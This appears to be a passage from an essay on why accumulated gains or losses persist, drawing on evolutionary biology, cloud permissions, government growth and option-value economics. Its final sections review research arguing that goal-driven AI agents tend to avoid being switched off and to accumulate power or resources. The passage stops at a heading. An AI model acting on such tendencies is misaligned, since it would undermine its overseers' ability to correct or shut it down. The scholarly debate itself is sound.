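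The version without the half-point disadvantage is more relevant to symmetric errors. Game A is then a fair coin, and game B, with winning chances of 10% at multiples of three and 75% elsewhere, breaks even. Mixing them at random gains the player about 25 units per 1,000 rounds. Adding symmetric errors thus makes a balanced process drift, even though being a gain does not make an error last longer. If the same coin were mixed with the mirror image of game B, with winning chances of 90% at multiples of three and 25% elsewhere, the player would lose about 25 units per 1,000 rounds.

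Critics rightly object that this is no paradox, because game B is a bad bet only at some levels of capital. It loses overall because playing it keeps returning the player to those levels, and game A changes how often that happens. The result therefore depends on odds that vary with the player's capital. If they didn't, any mixture of two losing games would lose, because an average of two expected losses is a loss. So the games give no reason to think that combining bad investments makes them good, unless the return on one depends on how the other changes the investor's holdings.

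The games don't create money either. The player's winnings come from whoever offers the 74.5% bet, and that person would presumably stop offering it after a while.

### What keeps the asymmetry in place

In the key office, the colleagues who get wrongly returned keys back act as the pawl. They do this because they need to open the doors, and it takes them time. If the project ended and nobody needed the rooms any more, wrong returns would last as long as surplus keys, and the drift of half a key a week would fall to zero. To predict whether an actor will keep accumulating resources, it is therefore more useful to ask who or what reverses its losses, and whether that will continue, than to measure its past growth rate.

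Colleagues act only when they find a door locked, so they respond to individual errors, like the computer that tracked the bead. A mechanism that responds this way can produce much more drift than one that acts regardless of errors, like the simplest flashing ratchet.

The analogy is weaker for errors by the mechanism itself. At a single temperature, the pawl's failures cancel the wheel's progress because the same heat causes both. No physical law links the colleagues' mistakes to the clerk's in this way. Even if the colleagues became so careless that they never corrected half of the wrong returns, the office would still gain a quarter of a key a week.

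The second law does not prevent accumulation in organisms, firms or computer systems, because they are never at thermal equilibrium. They run on food or electricity, and the energy needed to sustain a drift is tiny. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (Gnesotto, Mura and colleagues, 2017) reviews a lower limit on the heat that a steady random process must give off to keep its drift reliable. At room temperature, the limit is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules if the typical random variation is to be no more than 10% of the accumulated drift. Lifting a 10-gram key by one metre takes about 10¹⁷ times as much energy. In an office, people's time and attention limit correction.

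However, a supply of energy doesn't guarantee accumulation. *Rise of the Molecular Machines* notes that most of the molecules that chemists called motors in the 1990s and 2000s were really switches, because resetting them undid whatever they had done when driven. Similarly, an office that borrows keys for each project and returns them all afterwards ends up with no extra keys, however many projects it completes.

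Energy use at a small scale may not produce visible circulation at a larger one. Gnesotto and colleagues describe cell structures whose movements look like ordinary thermal jitter, although molecular motors drive parts of the cell. Researchers test whether such a structure is in balance by filming it, dividing its possible shapes into a grid of states, and counting how often it crosses each boundary in each direction. This method revealed a significant circulation in the seemingly random movements of primary cilia, the hair-like sensors on many cells.

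One could do the same with an institution's records by following individual keys, budgets or permissions and noting the route by which each arrived and left. A finite record nearly always shows some net circulation by chance, even when the system is in balance, so the count needs error bars. A balanced count wouldn't prove that the system is in balance, because the circulation may involve something that nobody recorded.

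## Why gains outlast losses in some systems and not in others

Suppose someone in the key office discovers that a surplus key opens a dry storeroom and starts keeping a bicycle there. Before that, the office could have returned the key without anyone noticing. Now returning it would bring a complaint within a day, just as returning a needed key does. The clerk's mistake has become much harder to undo, even though the office works no better than before.

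### Gains that other parts come to depend on

Biologists call the equivalent process in living cells *constructive neutral evolution*. It is constructive because the number of parts an organism can't do without goes up, and neutral because no step has to give the organism an advantage. Stoltzfus (1999) set out the general idea in *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution*, and Gray, Lukeš and colleagues (2010) later brought it to more biologists' attention in *Irremediable complexity?*

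Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, use a clock to illustrate how a gain can become hard to reverse. A battery drives a central gear, which turns the gears for the three hands. Someone adds another gear with its own power source, which makes no difference. Then the central gear loses its power, and the clock keeps running only because the new gear drives it. Removing the new gear would now stop the clock, even though it never improved the clock's timekeeping.

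In a cell, the added part might be a spare copy of a gene. While the spare is there, some mutations that would normally be harmful do no damage, so they can spread through the population by chance. Once they have spread, natural selection removes any descendants that lose the spare. *Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes* describes how a complex first gains a component, and how its older parts later lose the ability to work without it. Until they do, the component is still easy to lose.

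The part that compensates for a defect can exist before the defect does, contrary to the more familiar account. The order is clear in trypanosomes, for example, a group of parasites that includes the cause of sleeping sickness. Many genes in their mitochondria lack letters that the finished message needs, and short molecules called guide RNAs direct the cell to insert them into the message. Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues (2011), in *How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity*, report that one species uses more than 1,000 guides to insert 2,965 letters and delete 318, with the help of over 70 proteins. Each guide began as a copy of part of a gene. Stoltzfus pointed out that if the gene had already lost a letter, the copy would have lacked it too and could not have restored it. The guides must therefore be older than the defects they correct.

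Stoltzfus also used a calculation to explain why a gene that has started to rely on a guide rarely stops. Suppose a guide covers 12 sites and deletions are four times as common as insertions. After the first deletion, only an insertion at that site would make the guide unnecessary again, while a deletion at any of the other 11 sites would increase the gene's dependence. A second deletion is therefore 4 × 11 = 44 times as likely as a return to independence. The number of missing letters eventually levels off at an average of 9.6, because each site lacks its letter four-fifths of the time. The chance that all 12 letters are present is then (1/5)¹², or about one in 244 million.

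Within the gene, this is a directional bias, since deletions are more common and can happen in more places. It also makes the guide persist, because a mutation that destroys the guide is harmless only if all 12 letters are present, which almost never happens.

Lukeš and colleagues conclude that dependence will unavoidably increase wherever it has more ways to grow than to shrink. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* more cautiously calls the ratchet probabilistic, because the first mutation can still revert. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

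### A ring with one part too many

The most direct evidence concerns a pump that cells use to make some of their compartments acidic. The pump contains a rotating ring of proteins. Animals build the ring from two kinds of protein, while fungi need three, called Vma3, Vma11 and Vma16. *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, 2012) investigated how fungi came to need a third kind.

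They compared 139 related proteins from living species, inferred the most probable sequences of the ancestral ones, and made genes for them. Then they put these genes into yeast that lacked some of its own ring proteins. Such yeast can't grow in high levels of calcium chloride, so growth there showed that an ancestral protein had repaired the ring.

Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single protein whose gene was duplicated at least 800 million years ago. The reconstructed ancestor could replace either protein, and it partly restored growth in yeast that lacked both. Together with the ancestor of Vma16, it could replace all three modern proteins. After the duplication, each copy lost a different one of the surfaces that the ancestor had used to attach to its neighbours. Neither copy could then fill every position in the ring, so fungi needed both.

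Very small changes were enough to cause this. The two copies had accumulated 25 and 31 changes in their amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Introducing one of these changes into the ancestor stopped it from doing Vma3's job, and introducing a different one greatly weakened its ability to do Vma11's.

Finnigan and colleagues found no sign that the three-part ring did anything new, but they could test it only under conditions in which the ring is known to matter. They also said that nobody knew how general the result was. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* later found at least eight separate duplications that resemble the one behind this ring, so the fungal ring is probably not an isolated case. But similar sequence changes don't prove that the other rings also gained no new function.

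### Proteins that can no longer live alone

Many proteins work in pairs or larger groups. Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and their colleagues studied a family of hormone receptors that have formed pairs for 450 million years. They rebuilt ancient receptors in the laboratory and found that the ancient receptors worked no better in pairs than alone (UChicago Medicine, *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity*, 2020).

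The pairs lasted because mutations accumulated where the two proteins touch. Mutations often make a protein's surface more *hydrophobic*, or water-repellent. On an exposed surface, this can make proteins unstable or cause them to clump together, so selection removes the mutations. Between two partners, the surface is hidden from water and the same mutations do no harm. After enough of them have accumulated, the partners can't separate without exposing a harmful surface. The team called this a hydrophobic ratchet and found signs of it in most of the hundreds of protein families they examined.

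The chance of losing a partner therefore falls as the pair ages. A pair can separate easily at first but may become practically permanent over time. If an institution's gains behave the same way, an auditor can easily undo many of them in the first year but hardly any after twenty.

A broader comparison, *Cellular location shapes quaternary structure of enzymes* (Abrusán and Zelezniak, 2024), supports part of this picture. It traced the history of 311 groups of related enzymes. Enzymes that worked alone evolved to form complexes much more often than enzymes in complexes went back to working alone. But among enzymes already in complexes, gaining a further partner was about as common as losing one. The ratchet seems stronger for the first partner than for later ones.

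Complexes also seem to survive without being useful. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* found that even in complexes where each protein can bind its target by itself, 74% of the larger contact surfaces still changed more slowly than chance would predict. Unknown benefits could explain some of this. Abrusán and Zelezniak suggest, for example, that complexes may help keep the crowded interior of a cell fluid. About 70% of their enzyme clusters from inside cells form complexes, compared with about 30% of those from outside cells.

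### When dependence doesn't form

RuBisCO, the enzyme that plants and many microbes use to capture carbon dioxide, is a good counterexample. In *Structural plasticity enables evolution and innovation of RuBisCO assemblies*, Liu, Pereira and colleagues (2022) examined 28 present-day versions of one form of the enzyme and reconstructed 12 ancestral ones. The earliest ancestor was a pair of subunits. In one branch, its descendants changed to groups of six, back to pairs, and to groups of six again, and in some species they then returned to pairs.

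Liu and colleagues then changed a single amino acid in a group of six, and it separated into pairs. The pairs were less stable and fell apart at temperatures 10 to 13°C lower, but separating did not make them collapse. The surfaces where the pairs had joined were not water-repellent, so exposing them did little damage. The enzyme can't be reduced further than a pair, because it doesn't work as a single protein. Another branch has stayed in groups of six throughout, and Liu and colleagues suspect some unknown benefit is the reason.

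*Entrenchment and contingency in neutral protein evolution with epistasis* used a simulation to test whether a protein comes to depend on its earlier changes. A section of one protein evolved until it differed from its ancestor in about 52 places, and then the simulation reversed the changes one at a time. Reversals made the protein better about as often as they made it worse, so the old changes had not, on average, become necessary.

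Dependence can also persist after the part that caused it is gone. Some relatives of the trypanosomes have lost much of their RNA editing, so the process isn't strictly irreversible. But editing had made their proteins more water-repellent, and *Hydrophobicity-Driven Increases in Editing in Mitochondrial mRNAs during the Evolution of Kinetoplastids* suggests this change was hard to undo, because replacing one amino acid at a time would probably destabilise the protein.

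So a gain becomes permanent only if something else changes while it is there, in a way that makes removing it harmful. Age alone is not enough. In the key office, a surplus key that nobody uses is as easy to return after ten years as after ten days, provided somebody finds it.

### Surpluses that nobody notices

The surplus is often hard to find. Programs on a cloud service need permission for each action they take. As with the keys, a missing permission soon stops work, but nobody has a reason to look for an unused one.

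The best independent figures are for serverless applications, programs that a cloud provider runs only when something calls them. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 applications and found that 47.7% had permissions they didn't need. In 18.8%, the unneeded permissions included some that could help an intruder gain more access.

Companies that sell permission-management tools report more dramatic figures. Microsoft reported in 2023 that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Microsoft has a commercial interest here, but the two figures also count different things. One administrator role can include thousands of permissions, so one careless decision can add thousands of unused permissions to Microsoft's count but only one application to the other.

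Neither figure measures how long permissions stay unused or how often programs have too few. Developers may also grant broad access deliberately to avoid errors later, which would be a directional bias. The figures are what one would expect if surpluses last longer than shortages, but they don't prove it.

Whether surpluses last longer than shortages depends on how often people use things and how often they check them. A shortage lasts until someone next needs the missing item, and a surplus lasts until someone next checks for extras. In the key office, daily use and a yearly count make surpluses last longer. Shortages last longer for an emergency key that someone needs once in ten years on average. If the clerk returns that key by mistake, nobody may notice for a decade, while surplus keys last only until the yearly count. An office that made symmetric errors only with emergency keys would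 end up short of them.

A surplus can also shrink by accident. Suppose the office needs 100 keys, and the clerk's wrong returns are picked at random from the hooks. Colleagues retrieve a key they need, but nobody asks for a surplus one back. With 100 surplus keys, half of these returns would reduce the surplus. The office has about 22 surplus keys instead of 25 after one year, and about 230 instead of 500 after 20 years. An actor that gives things up without regard to their usefulness therefore corrects more of its mistakes as its surplus grows, although the surplus never stops growing.

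Software can help administrators find surplus permissions. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes an Amazon cloud tool that shows when someone last used each access policy, so that administrators can revoke idle ones. The tool can also draft a minimal policy from a user's recent activity, though the draft may be too strict. A permission that a program needs only for the annual accounts looks idle for 11 months. If an administrator removes it in March, the mistake may last until December.

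### Gains that somebody defends

A gain that everyone knows about can last because the people who benefit from it resist its removal. Economists and historians have used this idea to explain why governments grow. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found that public spending rose sharply in wars and other crises and did not fall all the way back. They argued that during a crisis, people get used to taxes they would earlier have thought intolerable. The economic historian Robert Higgs extended the argument to government powers and agencies in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987).

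Self-interest could explain why a gain persists when a few people receive it and many pay for it. Suppose a wartime programme costs $100 million a year and supports 1,000 people. Ending it would cost each of them $100,000 a year and save each of 100 million taxpayers $1. The 1,000 will organise to keep the programme, probably without organised opposition from the taxpayers.

How much of the increase in American federal spending during the Second World War lasted depends on how it is measured. Spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell below 12% by 1948, so only about 2 of the more than 30 percentage points remained. In dollars, spending in 1948 was about three times its 1940 level, partly because of inflation and economic growth. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to fewer than 2 million within two years, which was easier because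 most soldiers wanted to go home. Withholding income tax from wages, which began in 1943, is still in place.

Karen Rasler and William Thompson tested the idea statistically in *War Making and State Making* (1985), using long records of spending and taxation in Britain, the United States, France and Japan. They found lasting increases mainly after the largest wars, which they called global wars. Their results support a ratchet after a few exceptional events, but not after crises in general.

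The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule object to similar claims about emergency powers, most fully in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that ratchet accounts lack a mechanism that lets powers expand but not contract. If habit and vested interests protect whatever exists, they should also protect peacetime liberties against new powers. Ratchet accounts also overlook reversals. The US Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, expired in 1801. Britain abolished its wartime income tax in 1816, the year after Waterloo, and did not bring it back until 1842.

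Their objection is stronger for powers than for spending. An expansion may outlast a crisis because the crisis can overcome resistance to it, and nothing equally forceful pushes the other way when the crisis ends. But this mechanism needs people who would lose a lot if the expansion ended. A spending programme creates such people almost automatically, while a power to detain or censor mostly benefits the officials who use it. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, is a mixed example. Congress gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date, made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and let the other two lapse in 2020.

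Looking only at survivors is misleading here too, because people notice agencies that outlasted a war and forget those that closed. Even a complete count would measure only persistence and wouldn't show that officials make symmetric errors, because governments mostly expand in crises on purpose.

People can resist reversing losses too. If an office gives up a room by mistake and another department moves in, that department will resist giving it back. The clerk's mistaken returns are easy to reverse only because the building's management has no other use for the keys. Where resources are scarce and others are waiting for them, an actor's mistaken losses may last at least as long as its mistaken gains.

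### Damage that can't be repaired

In organisms that reproduce without sex, losses can outlast gains so reliably that a population steadily deteriorates. This process is called *Muller's ratchet*, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Offspring inherit all of their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes acquire new ones. Many different mutations can break a gene, but only a very specific one will repair it, so repairs are rare.

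Let $U$ be the average number of new harmful mutations per individual in each generation, and let each one reduce the number of surviving offspring by a fraction $s$. Selection then removes a mutation after about $1/s$ generations on average. By Little's law, the average individual carries $U/s$ mutations. If they are scattered at random in a population of $N$, the number of individuals with none at all is

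$$n_0 = N e^{-U/s}.$$

In a population of a million, with one new mutation for every ten births ($U = 0.1$) and each mutation reducing fitness by 1% ($s = 0.01$), the average individual carries 10 mutations and only about 45 individuals carry none. Those 45 are the fittest, but chance may eliminate them all in some generation. Without sex, the others can't produce mutation-free offspring, except through a rare repair. The fittest are then the 450 or so with one mutation, and that group shrinks towards 45 and is eventually lost too.

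Mutations with small effects are more dangerous here. If each mutation reduced fitness by 5% instead of 1%, about 135,000 individuals would carry none, and chance would practically never eliminate them. With the 1% effect, if the accumulated damage reduces the population to 100,000, the fittest group falls to about 5, so the next loss comes sooner. Biologists call this spiral *mutational meltdown*.

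Sexual reproduction stops the ratchet because two parents with damage in different genes can have a child that inherits the working copy of each. Whether gains or losses last longer therefore depends on whether an intact copy exists somewhere and whether the organism can get it.

In both Muller's ratchet and constructive neutral evolution, breaking something is easier than repairing it. The damage leaves the organism worse off unless a spare part compensates for it, in which case the organism comes to need the spare and ends up with more parts.

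Bacteria lose whole genes in a similar way. Alex Mira, Howard Ochman and Nancy Moran argued in *Deletional bias and the evolution of bacterial genomes* (2001) that the bias towards deletions keeps bacterial genomes small, because DNA that selection doesn't protect eventually disappears. This bias alone doesn't make a loss permanent, because free-living bacteria often pick up genes from one another and can regain lost genes that way.

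*Buchnera* bacteria have lived inside aphid cells for more than 100 million years. They have about 600 genes, while their free-living relative *E. coli* has more than 4,000. The aphid provides much of what they need, so many deletions did little harm when they happened. The losses became permanent because *Buchnera* has almost no opportunity to acquire replacement genes from other bacteria.

### Holdings that lapse unless someone pays

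A surplus also disappears sooner if it costs money to keep. In the United States, a patent expires unless its owner pays fees about 4, 8 and 12 years after receiving it. Owners will pay to keep a patent that earns them money but probably won't pay for one they have forgotten, so idle patents lapse without anyone having to look for them.

How long unused access rights last depends on what happens by default. Suppose rights expire after 12 months unless someone renews them. If nobody renews the unused ones, each lasts exactly a year. If managers approve half of those renewals out of habit, unused rights last two years on average, and if they approve 90%, ten years. Automatic renewal makes the surplus permanent again, even if the rules still require a yearly decision. Expiry can also remove rights that people need, but they tend to find out as soon as their access stops working.

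Upkeep has to be large enough for someone or something to respond to it. In evolution, as Stoltzfus explains, selection has little effect on differences in fitness much smaller than one divided by the *effective population size*, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. A useless protein that reduces fitness by one part in a million could survive by chance in an effective population of 10,000, but selection would usually eliminate it from one of 100 million. Abrusán and Zelezniak cite theoretical work suggesting that making proteins usually reduces fitness too little for selection to act on in organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants, but not in bacteria. The same may be true of institutions, since a small firm will probably notice a surplus employee before a surplus software licence.

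### How to tell which way persistence runs

The most direct way to test whether gains outlast losses is to list each gain and loss as it happens and check after a fixed time how many are still in effect. If 90% of gains and 50% of losses survive, 20 of each are usually enough to reveal the difference, which is then about three times as large as the typical effect of chance. If the rates are 52% and 48%, the difference is only twice as large as the typical effect of chance, even with 1,250 of each. The list has to include errors that somebody corrected within hours, which records often leave out. For example, an office that logs only its month-end stock would miss most of the clerk's wrong returns.

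When there is no time to wait, other observations can help.

| What to look at | Gains probably last longer if | Losses probably last longer if |
|---|---|---|
| How people discover errors | They need missing items often and rarely check for surplus ones | They rarely need missing items and often check for surplus ones |
| What has changed since the error | Others have come to rely on the gain | Others have taken over what the actor gave up |
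| Who would oppose a correction | A few people who benefit a lot from the gain | A few people who benefit a lot from the loss |
| What happens if nobody acts | Holdings continue | Holdings expire |
| Whether replacements are available | The actor can easily get back what it lost | The only source has gone |

These can conflict, and the table doesn't show which matters most, but an experiment can. Administrators sometimes switch off an apparently unused system to see whether anyone complains before they delete it. An organisation could do this with a random sample of old and new permissions. If switching off the old ones causes more trouble, people have probably come to depend on them. If neither causes any, the permissions have lasted only because nobody reviewed them, and regular reviews should be enough to remove them.

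## Irreversible choices and the value of keeping options open

An administrator who switches off an idle system can switch it back on if somebody complains, but one who deletes it cannot. Mistakes in irreversible steps like deletion have lasting effects on an actor's holdings, so the effects add up, as in the earlier examples. But an actor that foresees this will also hesitate before taking such steps, which usually pushes its holdings in the opposite direction.

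### Keeping something until more is known

Suppose a workshop has a spare part for an old machine. Nobody makes the part any more, so the workshop couldn't replace it after throwing it out. Storing it for the coming year costs 1. By the end of the year, the workshop will know whether it needs the part. There is a 0.2 chance that it does, in which case the part is worth 10. Otherwise the part is worthless, and storing it for good would cost another 3.

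If the workshop had to decide today, keeping the part for good would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 − 1 = −1.4. Throwing it out would be worth 0, so that would be the better choice. But the workshop can also keep the part for a year and then decide. That is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, because the workshop can throw the part out after a year if it proves useless, which avoids the loss of 3.

The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. A workshop that stored the part for a year and learned nothing would then throw it out and be 1 worse off. Learning improves the result from −1 to +1, so the quasi-option value is 2, and the workshop pays 1 in storage to get it.

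The value of keeping an option open depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and learning together. If the workshop already knew whether it would need the part, it would have no reason to wait. If it could replace the part next year for almost nothing, it could safely throw this one out.

The idea that keeping options open has value comes from two papers on the environment and public investment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value to people is uncertain. Development can't be undone, so waiting keeps both choices available. A decision-maker who ignores what they will learn later therefore underestimates the case for preservation. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect.

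Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If a mining company can discover what lies under a valley only by digging, it learns nothing by waiting, and a small trial dig may be the better choice. Even with independent learning, the irreversible step can be right. For example, if storage cost the workshop 3 a year instead of 1, keeping the part would be worth −1.

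### Careful and careless actors

A workshop should keep any such part that it has more than a 10% chance of needing if it will review the decision in a year, but the threshold rises to 31% if the decision is permanent. A workshop that plans a review therefore stores many parts that will probably be useless. If it has 100 parts like the one above, it keeps them all and throws out about 80 a year later.

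A visitor during that year who knew which parts would prove useful would count 80 parts wrongly kept and none wrongly thrown out. This would look like a strong bias toward keeping things, although every decision was right when the workshop made it. But the chance that a part will be useful is a good reason to keep it only if the workshop sets a date to check whether it has been. If nobody checks, each part is worth −1.4 and the 80 useless ones stay on the shelf.

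A careless workshop that makes symmetric errors has the opposite problem. Suppose it needs 50 of its 100 parts, but throws out 10 it needs and keeps 10 it doesn't. It has 50 parts, the right number. A year later it finds the 10 useless ones and throws them out, but it can't replace the 10 it lost, so it ends up with only 40 of the 50 it needs.

In the earlier notation, no mistaken acquisitions survive ($a = 0$) and all mistaken relinquishments do ($b = 1$), so the workshop loses half a part per error on average. If its review missed one useless part in five, the workshop would have to wrongly keep five parts for every one it wrongly threw out to end up with the right number. So irreversible relinquishment makes a forward-looking actor hold more than it needs for a while, but leaves an actor that errs at random with too little.

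### When acquisition is the irreversible step

Buying something can be as hard to undo as throwing it out. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build, has no resale value, and would earn 10 in its first year. At the end of that year, the owner will learn whether demand is strong or weak, which are equally likely. Ignoring interest, the factory's later earnings would be worth 180 if demand is strong and 60 if it is weak.

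Building at once is worth 10 + ½ × 180 + ½ × 60 − 100 = 30. Waiting is worth more, ½ × (180 − 100) = 40, because an owner who waits builds only if demand is strong. If the owner could sell the factory for its full price when demand proved weak, building at once would be worth 50 and there would be no reason to wait.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this reasoning standard in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can't resell its equipment should invest only when the expected return exceeds the ordinary cost by some margin, and that margin should be wider when uncertainty is greater.

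Dixit and Pindyck's option value is easily confused with quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the two are related. In the factory example, waiting a year without learning anything would be worth 20, and the information adds another 20, which is the quasi-option value. But the owner also gives up 10 in first-year earnings by waiting, so being able to wait adds only 10 to the value of the project, which is Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

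### Why firms can still end up with too much capital

A higher bar for investment doesn't necessarily leave firms with less equipment in the long run, because a firm that can't sell a machine still has it when demand falls. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (Abel and Eberly, 1999) works out the combined result of these two effects for a firm whose demand grows on average but fluctuates at random. The firm can buy capital at a fixed price but can never sell it, and the capital never wears out.

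They call the reluctance to invest the *user-cost effect*, because irreversibility raises the yearly return a firm must expect from a unit of capital before buying it. A new firm therefore starts with less capital than it would if it could resell. The *hangover effect* increases a firm's capital, because a firm that can't resell keeps the amount that fits the highest demand it has ever had, like the ministry's staff allowance in the earlier example, while one that can resell adjusts to current demand.

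The long-run capital stock, compared with that of a firm that can resell, is the product of the two effects. The user-cost effect multiplies the stock by a factor between 0.368 and 1. The hangover effect multiplies it by

$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average growth rate of demand and $\sigma$ its volatility. In the model this factor is always below 2. The table shows two cases that Abel and Eberly calculated, both with an interest rate of 10%.

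| | Demand grows 2.5% a year, volatility 20% | Demand grows 9% a year, volatility 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra return the firm requires before investing | 11% | 23% |
| User-cost factor | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Hangover factor in the long run | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| Long-run capital compared with a firm that can resell | 1.20 | 0.86 |

In the first case, a new firm that can't resell its capital buys a third less than one that can, but its expected capital stock is 20% higher in the long run. By the paper's formula, the hangover takes about 13 years to offset the initial caution. In the second case it never does, and the firm's expected stock stays 14% lower.

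Higher volatility with the same average growth strengthens both effects, so it doesn't determine which is larger. Firms become more reluctant to invest, but past peaks in demand also rise further above current demand. Abel and Eberly showed that irreversibility always increases long-run capital per worker, because a firm can lay off workers in a slump but can't sell its machines. They also showed that it doesn't always increase total capital, although economists had taken earlier work by Samuel Bentolila and Giuseppe Bertola to mean that it did.

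The assumption that capital never wears out probably exaggerates the hangover effect. If machines lasted ten years, a surplus from an old boom would disappear as they wore out, just as mistaken gains disappear when they expire.

Each firm in the model buys the right amount given what it knows, and the surplus comes from good luck that didn't last. So idle machines don't prove that a firm's managers were careless or wanted a bigger firm for its own sake.

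The workshop can't take back what it throws out, so if it is careful it throws out less, but the losses it does make are permanent. The factory's owner can't sell what he has bought, so he buys less but is stuck with any surplus. In both cases caution and persistence have opposite effects on how much the actor ends up with, so predicting whether irreversibility leaves it with more or less requires knowing the size of both.

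### Counting the goals that favour more options

The workshop keeps its options open because it doesn't yet know what it will need. A similar argument applies when an agent (anything that chooses actions to reach a goal) knows exactly what it wants, but the person predicting its behaviour doesn't know its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and co-authors, 2021) introduced the best-known version of this argument, as part of the debate about whether advanced AI would try to gain power.

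Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this counting argument with Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose one of these three outcomes is worth 10 to him, another 5 and the third 0, but we don't know which is which. There are six ways to assign the values.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
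|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six assignments. Any three different values would give the same count as 10, 5 and 0. With 99 kinds of fruit on the right instead of two, going right would be best in 99% of the assignments.

Turner and his co-authors proved a more general result for agents that move between a limited number of states and collect a reward in each. If one option leads to a set of possible futures and a second leads to a similar set plus some extra ones, then at least as many ways of assigning the rewards favour the second option as favour the first. Being switched off leads to only one future, so most assignments favour staying on. They also conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense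 of others, but did not prove this.

The 2021 theorems assume that the agent always makes the best possible choice. Turner and Tadepalli replaced this assumption with a weaker condition called *retargetability*. A decision-maker is retargetable towards the larger set of outcomes if any setting that leads it to choose the smaller set can be rearranged so that it chooses the larger one. If each such setting can be rearranged in $n$ ways, and no two settings rearrange into the same one, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. In Pac-Man, $n$ is 2, because the ghost's value can be swapped with the cherry's or with the apple's.

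Some decision-makers don't meet this condition. One that always goes left, whatever its settings, is not retargetable, and neither is one that can't reach the other outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with many rooms, an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change to its rewards could have sent it anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since people want algorithms they can direct towards many tasks.

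### From more options to more resources

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes having more options from having more resources and argues that the difference matters. Gallow imagines an agent with randomly drawn desires, where every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and asks what we could predict about its choices.

In a single decision between two actions, random desires favour neither. For example, an office might rate each of ten rooms at random, with high and low ratings equally likely. If it must choose between room 1 and a room that somebody will pick at random from the other nine, it is equally likely to prefer either. But if it can choose for itself among the other nine later, it will prefer to wait in nine cases out of ten, because that is how often its favourite room is among them. The later choice creates this bias, and Gallow finds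 quite generally that agents with random desires tend towards actions that leave them more choices later.

They also tend to choose actions that leave less to chance and, in many situations, to keep their present desires. But Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving their own abilities or staying alive, all of which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed in *Superintelligence* (2014) as useful for almost any goal.

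In Gallow's Russian roulette example, a bias towards having more choices leads an agent to risk its life. In each round, the agent can either stop, which ends the game safely, or play, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, there are 11 possible plans, from stopping immediately to playing every round. Only one plan avoids playing, so an agent equally likely to adopt any of them has a 10-in-11 chance of playing at least once. An agent that plans to play all ten rounds has a 16% chance of surviving.

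Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who buys two tickets in a million-ticket lottery is twice as likely to win as someone who buys one, but neither should expect to win.

Tarsney (2025) defends a limited form of the claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replying to Gallow and to an earlier version of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad. Suppose an agent can do everything in situation A that it could do in situation B, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose A. If A improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose A and may accept some risk to get there.

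This covers survival in the simplest case, since an agent that stays alive can usually still do nothing. It is consistent with the roulette example, where playing may kill the agent and stopping rules that out, so neither choice includes everything the other offers.

Most real choices are like that, as Tarsney accepts, because gaining one thing usually means giving up another. Suppose a draw will assign an office one of ten rooms. The office can either rule out one room and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one room three times as likely as each of the others. An office that would be happy with any room but one should rule that room out, which guarantees a good result. An office that wants only one room should make that room more likely, which gives it a 25% chance of getting the room, compared with 11% if it ruled out a different one. Neither option gives more power in a sense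 that would let us predict an office's choice without knowing what it wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can make such predictions.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether resources are worth the time and risk of acquiring them. Nobody disputes that they would be useful for most goals if acquiring them took neither. Gallow argues that it usually takes one or the other, and that an agent may have better things to do. Tarsney expects the prediction to be strongest where an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any agent would find that worth a great deal of effort and risk. The prediction would be much less informative in a world with many strong rivals.

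### Whether the count predicts what an agent will do

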